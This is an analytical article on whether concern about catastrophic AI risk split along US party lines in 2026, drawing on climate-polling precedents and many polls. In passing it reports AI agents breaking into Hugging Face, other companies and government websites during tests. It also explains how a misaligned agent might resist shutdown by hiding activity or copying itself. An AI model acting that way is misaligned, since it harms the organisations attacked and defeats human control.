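# Partisan Polarization of AI Risk After a Crisis

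## What it means for a risk to become partisan

A risk becomes partisan when people's views of the danger come to depend on which party they support. The process draws most attention after a crisis, which can unite a country around a threat or turn belief in the threat into a mark of party membership. Climate change in the United States is the standard example. In 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told the polling firm Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the Republican figure had fallen to 41% and the Democratic figure had risen to 76% (Gallup, 2008). The partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer, had grown from 1 point to 35.

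Catastrophic AI risk is a newer risk that could become partisan in the same way. It is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, up to human extinction. People could use AI to do deliberate damage, for instance by designing a biological weapon. People could also lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. Developers now build AI systems as agents, which receive a goal and then take many steps on their own, such as writing code, running it and using other computers. If training has in effect given a system a different goal from the one its developers intended, the system may take steps that nobody wanted. Shutting the system down would keep it from reaching its goal, so a capable enough system could act to prevent shutdown by hiding its activity or copying itself to other machines. Experts disagree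 widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

Surveys often combine worry about this danger with more ordinary worries about AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of American and British respondents, averages each respondent's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI will cause widespread unemployment, that we risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions, that military AI could escalate conflicts, and that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. Someone who completely agrees with the first three and completely disagrees with the fourth still scores 5.5, above the American average of 5.15, so a high score is weak evidence that a respondent fears a catastrophe.

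### Polarization and politicization

Polarization commonly refers either to positions on issues or to how the two camps regard each other, and Knight Foundation's *Fear and Loathing in American Politics* (2020) compares the two meanings.

Issue polarization means that supporters of different parties move apart in what they believe or want on a given issue, as in Gallup's global warming figures. Scholars disagree about whether ordinary Americans have polarized across issues in general. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reviews this disagreement. Some scholars point out that the average distance between where Democrats and Republicans place themselves ideologically nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004, while others hold that the median citizen is still a centrist.

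Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. One experiment in the review tested for it without involving policy. People chose between two high-school students for a college scholarship, and about 80% of Democrats and of Republicans chose the applicant from their own party. Even when the other party's applicant had better grades (an average of 4.0 against 3.5), the probability that a partisan picked the better student never rose above 30%. The standard survey measure is a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because they came to like the other party less.

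Iyengar and colleagues treat dislike of the other party as distinct from disagreement over policy, because dislike can grow while disagreement shrinks. But the two are connected. Where dislike is already strong, people can start asking which side is warning about a new danger even if the parties have never disagreed about it.

An issue is politicized when parties openly fight over it, whether or not the public has divided. The debate over global warming in autumn 1997 is an example, which Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) followed closely in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*. On October 6, President Bill Clinton's administration began campaigning for the Kyoto treaty, an international agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore championed the cause, while many prominent Republicans and conservatives voiced scepticism. The parties'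 leaders were now fighting over the issue, although their voters had given Gallup almost identical answers about it that same year.

Researchers who study news coverage use "politicized" more loosely. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020) treats coverage as politicized to the degree that politicians feature in it. A story about leaders of both parties joining forces against an epidemic would therefore count as highly politicized, though it would not meet the stricter definition, which requires open conflict. The paper measures polarization separately, by how far the language around mentions of Democrats differs from the language around mentions of Republicans. An earlier study, *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020), applied both measures to American newspapers and found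 that climate coverage had become more politicized and more polarized.

### Four places where a gap can open

People can disagree about whether a danger is real, how large it is, how much priority it deserves compared with other problems, and what anyone should do about it. Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, which has surveyed Americans on global warming since 1995, keeps these questions separate, which is useful because the answer to one can be a poor guide to the others. In the first of the 1997 surveys by Krosnick and colleagues, 77% of Americans thought the world's temperature had probably been rising, but only 33% expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem, compared with 76% for crime. Only 9% called global warming extremely important to them personally, yet 88% wanted the government to limit air pollution by American businesses.

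Party gaps vary in the same way. In Gallup's 2008 poll, the parties differed by 35 points on whether the effects of warming had begun and by 21 points on whether it would seriously threaten people within their lifetimes.

Early on, American officials disagreed about AI mostly over how to address its risks. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. In it, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something innovators could easily deal with. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight. The survey covered only 129 legislators, about a third of them Democrats, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the contrast between the 6-point gap on concern and the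 29-point gap on regulation.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of local elected officials, found the same pattern. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, with modest differences over health and quality of life, but disagreed over some policies. They differed most on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules. A pollster who asked these officials only about basic income would have concluded that the parties disagreed deeply about AI.

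### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed harm that puts a problem on the public agenda. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997 as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a definable place or community, or reveals the possibility of future harm to one. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw wide attention but seldom lead to new laws.

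Scholars disagree about whether a slow crisis counts as a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not fit the classic definition, since it unfolded over months, experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm had no geographical boundary. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a prime example. For AI, the clause about future harm in Birkland's definition is more useful. An AI agent's break-in to a company's computers may do little damage and still qualify if it shows people what a more capable system could do.

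People can pay attention to the same event and still disagree about what it means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that organized groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. If the groups on each side have ties to a party, their struggle can produce party cues, the signals of where leaders stand that supporters use to form a view.

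### Testing whether a shock divided the parties

To find out whether an event polarized opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after it and split the answers by party. Krosnick and colleagues did this for the Kyoto debate. They telephoned 688 adults between September 17 and October 5, 1997, finishing the day before the White House campaign began, and asked another 725 the same questions between December 20 and February 13, after the debate was over. Between the two surveys, the number of television news stories on the subject rose from 12 in three months to 224 in the next three.

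The debate barely changed national opinion. The share of people who thought warming had been happening went from 77% to 79%, and the share who called it a very or extremely serious problem went from 33% to 32%. But strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's positions and strong Republicans had moved away from them, and these shifts offset each other in the totals.

The arithmetic is simple. If *D* and *R* are the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who express concern, then

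change in gap = (*D* after − *R* after) − (*D* before − *R* before) = (change in *D*) − (change in *R*).

The second form shows that very different movements can produce the same change in the gap. The table gives two cases, and **all its numbers are invented**. In each, a pollster asks whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, then asks again after an AI accident.

| Invented case | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Partisan gap, before → after |
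|---|---|---|---|
| A: concern rises in both parties | 50% → 75% | 45% → 55% | 5 → 20 points |
| B: concern falls in one party | 50% → 50% | 45% → 30% | 5 → 20 points |

The gap widens by 15 points in both cases. But in case A the accident has persuaded people in both parties, and a majority of each is now concerned. If the parties are of equal size, overall concern has risen from 47.5% to 65%. In case B overall concern has dropped to 40%, and Republicans are less worried than before the accident. A politician would find votes for a safety law in both parties in case A, but in only one in case B. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of concern in each party.

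Gallup's climate polls show a slow version of each case. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of people who expected global warming to pose a serious threat in their lifetimes rose from 21% to 29% among Republicans and from 36% to 50% among Democrats, which resembles case A. Between 2003 and 2008, the share who thought human activity was the main cause fell from 52% to 42% among Republicans and rose from 68% to 73% among Democrats. The Democratic rise was within the margin of error, so this is close to case B.

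### How the test goes wrong

A change in a question's wording can widen the partisan gap in a poll even when opinions haven't changed. The best-known demonstration is *"Global warming" or "climate change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011), an experiment with 2,267 people. Only 44.0% of Republicans said the phenomenon was real when the question called it "global warming", compared with 60.2% when it was called "climate change". Democrats answered almost identically either way, so the partisan gap was 42.9 points with "global warming" and 26.2 with "climate change". Other researchers have challenged the effect, but a pollster who switches terms between two surveys cannot rule it out. Polls on AI have a similar problem, since the same person may well answer differently when asked about "risks from AI", "AI safety" or "human extinction".

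Switching pollsters is risky for related reasons. Krosnick and colleagues note that when interviewers read a question aloud, people are slightly more likely to choose the last answer offered. Their interviewers also pressed anyone who said "don't know" to choose an answer. A firm that orders its answers differently, or accepts "don't know", will get different percentages even if public opinion hasn't changed.

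Party membership can change as well. Suppose 45 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI, and 15 of those 45, angry at their party's response to an accident, start calling themselves independents. Of the 85 who remain, 30 are worried, or 35%. Republican concern appears to have dropped by 10 points, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. This is probably a minor problem over a few weeks because, as Iyengar and colleagues note, party identity rarely changes over a lifetime. It matters more over decades, because Americans have increasingly sorted themselves into the party that matches their ideology. Pollsters can avoid the problem with a panel, interviewing the same people twice and classifying them by the party they named the first time.

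A poll's headline margin of error understates the uncertainty in its results for each party, because each party is only part of the sample. Suppose that each wave of a poll includes 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans. The margin on one party's share is then about 5 points. The change in the gap between the parties combines the errors of four such shares, so its margin is twice as large, about 10 points. (With *n* supporters of each party in each wave, and shares near 50%, it is roughly 196/√*n* points.) The poll could therefore detect the 15-point jump in the invented table but not a jump of 8 points. To detect a change of 5 points, the pollster would need about 1,500 supporters of each party in each wave.

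Hatz and colleagues ran into this difficulty, with fewer than 200 Democrats in each wave. Between 2022 and 2023, support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. But their model, which used the full five-point range of answers and corrected for multiple comparisons, showed no significant difference between the parties in how much their answers had changed. They list the small subgroups among the study's limits. They also drew a new sample for the second wave, so they could not track changes in individuals' views.

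The last trap is crediting an event with widening a gap that was already growing. From 1997 to 2008, the gap between the parties on whether the effects of global warming had begun widened by an average of about 3 points a year. Polls taken a year before and a year after almost any event in that period would probably have shown a wider gap, whether or not the event had anything to do with it. Detecting such a trend takes several polls from before the event. If the gap in the invented table had been 1 point two years before the accident, 3 points one year before and 5 points just before it, the trend alone would have widened the gap to 7 points a year after the accident, and the accident could account for at most 13 of the 15 points of widening.

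## American opinion on AI before and after the incidents of 2026

American pollsters have asked at least one question about AI in the same words since 2021, so opinion in 2026 can be compared with the earlier trend. The effects of the year's events are harder to separate, because the first big break-in by AI agents and the president's claim that fears about AI were a hoax came only two months apart, and the most detailed polls by party were taken after both, in the second half of September.

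### The events, July to November

- July 11–13: AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it describes in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
- July 30: Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.
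- August 26: METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in.
- Early September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, proposed banning the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
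- September 12: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.
- September 14: President Donald Trump called fears about AI a hoax.
- By September 25: OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.
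- September 29: Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.
- November 3: Democrats won back the House and the Senate in the midterm elections.

On September 13, Trump called the people asking for an AI slowdown a negative force. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Stan, 2026) describes his Truth Social posts from the next day. Trump wrote that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax, compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. In another post he attributed the "AI Hoax" to the "Radical Left Dumocrats" and likened it to a "Global Warming Scam". The loudest warnings that month had come from company executives and researchers, but Trump attributed the fear to Democrats. This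 gave his supporters a party cue that tied AI to global warming, on which the parties had been far apart for years.

Trump's allies backed him. Vice President JD Vance called the executives' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse", House Speaker Mike Johnson made clear that he did not want Congress to take up the issue, and David Sacks, often described as Trump's chief influence on AI, spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public. But the Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* lists Republicans who broke ranks. Senators Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz wanted Congress to act. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the populist right, told a Washington forum on September 15 that the country needed time to make the right decision. He headlined the forum with Sanders, as Common Dreams describes in *Poll Shows 63%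 of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Republican voters therefore heard some prominent figures on their own side disagree with Trump's clear position.

### Opinion before the break-ins

For years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2025, the two parties were about equally concerned for the first time, at 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). A year later, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact*). The table shows the share of each party who were more concerned than excited,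 counting independents who lean toward a party as its supporters.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Between 2023 and 2026, the balance of concern about AI between the parties swung by 20 points. Democrats and Republicans each account for half of the swing, but they moved at different times. Almost all of the Republican decline had happened by June 2025. Over the following year, concern rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 1 among Republicans, so most of the newest gap comes from the Democratic increase. After 2023, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderates in either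 party.

Pew published these figures on September 16, two days after the hoax posts. But it interviewed people in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither the break-ins nor the posts can explain the results. The figures are also about AI in daily life, which covers far more than catastrophic risk. Some of the rise among Democrats may be about jobs. The share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%.

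Other surveys from the same period also show a narrow partisan gap in 2025 and a wider one by spring 2026. In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin team asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans answered very or extremely risky (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were worried that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. That question did not single out AI, so respondents could have had nuclear weapons in mind.

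The parties differed by a similar amount on the pace of AI development. In May, the weekly Economist/YouGov poll, which YouGov summarized in *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026), found that 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans thought it was too fast. The poll covered 1,549 adult citizens, about a third of them in each party, so the margin of error on the 9-point gap is roughly 6 points. The parties probably differed, but perhaps by as little as 3 points.

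Attitudes to AI companies had shifted further. Each year Axios and the Harris Poll rate the reputations of the most visible American brands. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of the industry may have reassured Republicans.

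Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. It had clashed with the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute produced the largest partisan split of the spring. In early March, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) found that Democrats supported letting companies limit how the military uses their tools by 64% to 10%, while Republicans opposed it by 47% to 24%. Respondents took their cue from whether the president in the dispute belonged to their own party.

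Republicans had not become enthusiastic about AI. In a poll taken around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 46% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 28% a negative one. But Gallup (2026) found that although Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, their trust had also fallen the most in a year, from 41% to 35%. Among registered voters overall, 57% said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the reverse, according to an NBC News poll of 1,000 people taken from February 27 to March 3 and reported by The Washington Times (2026).

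### The September polls

The poll taken closest to the hoax posts was Politico's. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online between September 13 and 15 and grouped them by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. The conservative outlet Blaze Media, in *Poll* (2026), presented the results as evidence that both sides had the same fear. The two sides did match on the most alarmed answer, with 17% of both Trump voters and those who had backed his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, thinking that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a "significant" risk, and 27% and 29% a "moderate" one. In total, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk.

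Harris and Trump voters disagreed somewhat more over what to do. Of Harris voters, 58% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 28% wanted it to continue. Trump voters were nearly evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. Competition with China is probably one reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump voters in particular prioritize keeping the American lead over other countries. Voters who believe the danger is real may still reject a pause if they expect China to continue development.

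CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18, after Trump's supporters had a few days to absorb his posts. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and more wanted to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

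In The Economist's poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from September 24 to 28, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the speed was about right and 8% that it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

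Even so, in the AP-NORC poll about 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Among other aims, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 29, found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, which is too many to come from one party.

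The following table sets the main party results side by side, in the order in which the pollsters collected them.

| Poll and dates | Respondents | Answer counted | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop (Pew), June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 7–16, 2025 | 2,519 adults | AI very or extremely risky for society | 47% | 49% | 2 |
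| YouGov, March 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 37% | 46% | 9 |
| YouGov for the Economist, May 9–11, 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens | AI development is moving too fast | 68% | 77% | 9 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 49% | 56% | 7 |
| Public First for Politico, September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults, by 2024 vote | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 61% | 72% | 11 |
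| Same poll | Same | Pause AI development | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| YouGov for the Economist, September 18–21, 2026 | Adults | Risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | Adults | AI is developing too fast | About 50% | About 75% | About 25 |

The apparent steady widening of the partisan gap in the last column is hard to interpret because almost every row has its own question, and some questions divide people more easily than others. "Very serious" counts only the most worried answer, while "at least moderate" counts three answers out of a longer list. Two YouGov polls in mid-September, one for CBS News and the other for the Economist, were at most a few days apart, yet the first found little partisan pattern overall and the second found a 24-point gap. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so little time. It is more likely that the parties agreed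 on many questions about AI but disagreed sharply about how serious the risks were.

### Whether Republican concern fell

Pew's series shows that Republican concern fell between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off, but it stops in June 2026.

In a longer-running question, YouGov asks how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults chose one of the two most worried answers (18% and 25%), according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Democrats and Republicans held similar views at the time. A YouGov poll that August found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

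According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the worried share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Conservatives and Republicans overlap heavily but are not the same group, and moderates hardly moved in Pew's data, so the parties probably differ less than liberals and conservatives do.

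With only two dates to compare, a trend that looks flat may include a dip between them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported that just 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed in late 2024 were concerned about AI ending the human race. If conservatives shared in that national drop, their 44% in September 2026 would be a recovery, perhaps caused by the break-ins or the warnings. Their worry could then have risen over the summer, but more slowly than liberals' worry.

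The polls suggest that Republican concern about the pace of AI fell, though this is less certain. Between YouGov's poll in May and AP-NORC's in late September, the share saying "too fast" went from 77% to about 75% among Democrats and from 68% to about 50% among Republicans. But the two polls aren't directly comparable. The national figure fell from 71% to 64%, and it seems unlikely that a summer of break-ins made Americans less worried about AI. If national opinion didn't change and AP-NORC's method simply yields answers 7 points lower, the May figures on AP-NORC's scale would be about 70% for Democrats and 61% for Republicans. Democrats would then have risen by 5 points and Republicans fallen by 11. If national concern actually rose, the pollsters must differ by more than 7 points, and each point of that rise would make the Republican fall one point smaller. A national rise of 11 points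 would eliminate it.

The Republican figures after June are therefore compatible with a fall, no change or a slow rise in worry. In each case, Democrats became more worried relative to Republicans.

### Incidents, warnings and hoax posts

The partisan gap in concern about AI predates the three incidents of the summer, though they could have widened it. By the spring, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the pace of AI and about technology causing human extinction, and by June they had also overtaken Republicans in Pew's series.

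How much the incidents widened the partisan gap depends on how much it would have grown without them. Pew's balance shifted toward Democrats by about 7 points a year between 2023 and 2026. If the gap on the question on pace had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from 9 points in May to about 12 by late September. AP-NORC found a gap of about 25 points. The incidents could explain at most the remaining 13 points, and some of those are due to the change of pollster.

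No poll in the table can separate the effect of the break-ins from that of the industry's warnings. Pollsters could have measured the effect of the Hugging Face attack alone in the two months before Amodei's essay, but the September polls began the day after the essay appeared. People who told Public First that AI might destroy humanity may have been thinking of 700 agents attacking a company, Coxon's resignation, or films they had seen.

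The effect of the hoax posts is a little easier to isolate. Public First started interviewing the day before Trump wrote them and finished the day after, so its results, which show gaps of 11 and 14 points, mostly reflect what Trump voters thought before his message had spread. The wider gaps come from polls taken one and two weeks later. That order is consistent with Republicans taking their cue from the president, though the CBS News poll, taken between these polls, doesn't fit that explanation well.

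In May, independents were closer to Republicans than to Democrats on both questions. They answered the question on pace almost exactly as Republicans did (69% and 68%), and 50% of them were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, against 46% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. In the Economist poll after Trump's posts, independents were closer to Democrats, 8 points from them and 16 from Republicans. This is what one would expect if the break-ins and warnings had worried people in general and Trump's posts had held his own party back.

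There are other explanations. Perhaps few Republicans were ever willing to call AI's risks "very serious", whatever they thought about its speed. Trump's average approval rating in May was also already the lowest of his two terms, and some Republicans worried about AI who had soured on him may have begun to call themselves independents. Politico's poll avoids that problem by grouping people by their 2024 vote, which does not change, and its gaps are smaller.

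Democrats were also getting cues from politicians, including Sanders with his bill and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who called for mandatory safeguards. Some of the gap between the parties in late September may come from Democrats following their own leaders. The AP-NORC poll is also harder to interpret because OpenAI announced its pause in training during the interviews or just before them.

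### After the accord and the election

All of these polls came before September 29, when Trump signed an accord on controlling AI, whose dangers he had dismissed two weeks earlier. His supporters now had conflicting cues. A Republican could take the accord as a sign that the danger was real, or as proof that the president had it under control.

A YouGov question on whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative could help tell these apart. In March, 47% of Americans expected entirely or mostly negative effects and 16% expected positive ones. YouGov asked Americans about the same subject on November 5, two days after the election, in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). Comparing the parties' answers on the two dates would avoid the change of pollster that complicates the September figures, but any difference between them would still reflect everything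 that happened in between.

The midterm elections are weak evidence of public opinion on AI. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) attributes the defeat mainly to inflation, corruption and weariness with Trump. Voters who turned against him over grocery prices may well have disagreed with him about AI too, but we can't infer that from their votes.

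Britain is a partial comparison, because people there heard the same warnings in September. The title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates that worry grew there too. If Conservative and Reform UK voters became as worried as Labour voters, Trump's posts would be a likelier cause of the American gap. If they were less worried, the cause would more likely be something conservatives in both countries share, such as a dislike of regulation.

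## How people take their view of a risk from their party

When President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, he told Republicans where their leader stood on a question that many had barely considered. The polls from the following weeks cannot show how many changed their minds because of him. Experiments on other issues help explain this kind of influence, because researchers can give some people a party cue, such as a leader's position, and withhold it from others. These experiments leave little doubt that cues can move opinion. Political scientists disagree about why people respond to them, and the reason affects whether more evidence about AI would bring the parties closer or push them further apart.

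### Learning what to think from leaders

Most people pay little attention to politics. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that they mostly hold a mixture of half-formed considerations rather than settled opinions. In his account, people first have to receive a message, which takes some attention to the news. They then accept it unless they recognize that it conflicts with their own leanings, and to recognize this, they usually need to know who is behind it. When a pollster later asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

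Zaller's model predicts that if both parties' leaders send the same message, the people who follow the news most closely adopt it most readily. If the leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans accept their own side's message and reject the other's, so their views grow further apart. People who ignore the news hardly change their views.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) uses repeated interviews with the same people to examine whether voters choose candidates who share their positions or adopt the positions of candidates they already prefer. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush and Al Gore disagreed about investing Social Security contributions in the stock market. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred, and few switched candidates over the issue.

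Arguments can still sway people when the parties don't seem too far apart. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave Americans strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and about legal status for immigrants brought to the country as children. People sided with the stronger argument when the parties appeared only mildly divided. When the parties appeared far apart, people followed their own party even if the other side had the better argument, and they were more confident in their opinions.

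### Protecting one's place in a group

The law professor Dan Kahan proposed a different explanation. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the person can lose the trust of friends and colleagues if their community treats that opinion as a sign of disloyalty. People in that position have more to gain from fitting in than from being right, so, usually without noticing, they accept evidence that supports the group's view and look for flaws in the rest. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

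In a 2012 survey of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people with better numeracy and scientific knowledge were more divided about climate change. They grouped people by cultural outlook instead of party. Better numeracy and knowledge went with less worry about climate change among people who favoured individualism and social hierarchy, and with slightly more worry among people with egalitarian and communal values. If Americans disagreed because they didn't understand the science, those who understood it better should have agreed more.

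Zaller's model can also explain this result. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reviews evidence that college-educated Democrats and Republicans differ more from each other than less educated ones do when party leaders openly disagree, because college-educated people are better at recognizing party cues and working out what people like them think. Numerate people may likewise just know better where their party stands.

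Kahan and colleagues tested this more directly in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), a study of about 1,100 people. Some saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number, but 25% of users got worse, compared with 16% of non-users. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. Highly numerate people did well on the skin cream problem, but on the gun problem they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics.

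If people with greater numerical ability are more prone to politically motivated reasoning, better explanations of AI risk might deepen a party divide by giving skilled partisans more material to argue with. But the evidence for this link is disputed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no such association in a large representative sample of Americans.

### Testing the argument on AI

Applied to AI, the case for expecting a party divide has four steps:

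1. The risk of an AI catastrophe is complex and remote from daily life.
2. Most voters therefore have no settled view of their own about it.
3. Party leaders take opposing positions.
4. Voters adopt their leaders' positions and divide along party lines.

AI risk is complex. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Only 24% knew that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, work by prediction. The question offered three answers, so random guessing would have done better. Many people evidently had a wrong idea of how AI works rather than no idea.

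It is less clear whether the risk still seems remote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that appeals to extinction risk may not be a viable way to mobilize the public, and finds little strong evidence that a much-publicized expert statement on AI risk increased interest in regulation. That was before AI agents broke into a real company. People who have read about the attack still need someone to explain whether it foreshadows anything worse, but an engineer or an independent evaluator could do that instead of a politician.

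Voters seem surer about the problem than about the remedy. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Yet when the researchers asked people to describe the likely effects in their own words, 30% of the answers amounted to "don't know" or could not be classified. This suggests that leaders could more easily divide voters over particular laws than over whether to worry. Similarly, in the early surveys of American officials, the parties agreed about AI's risks but disagreed about regulation.

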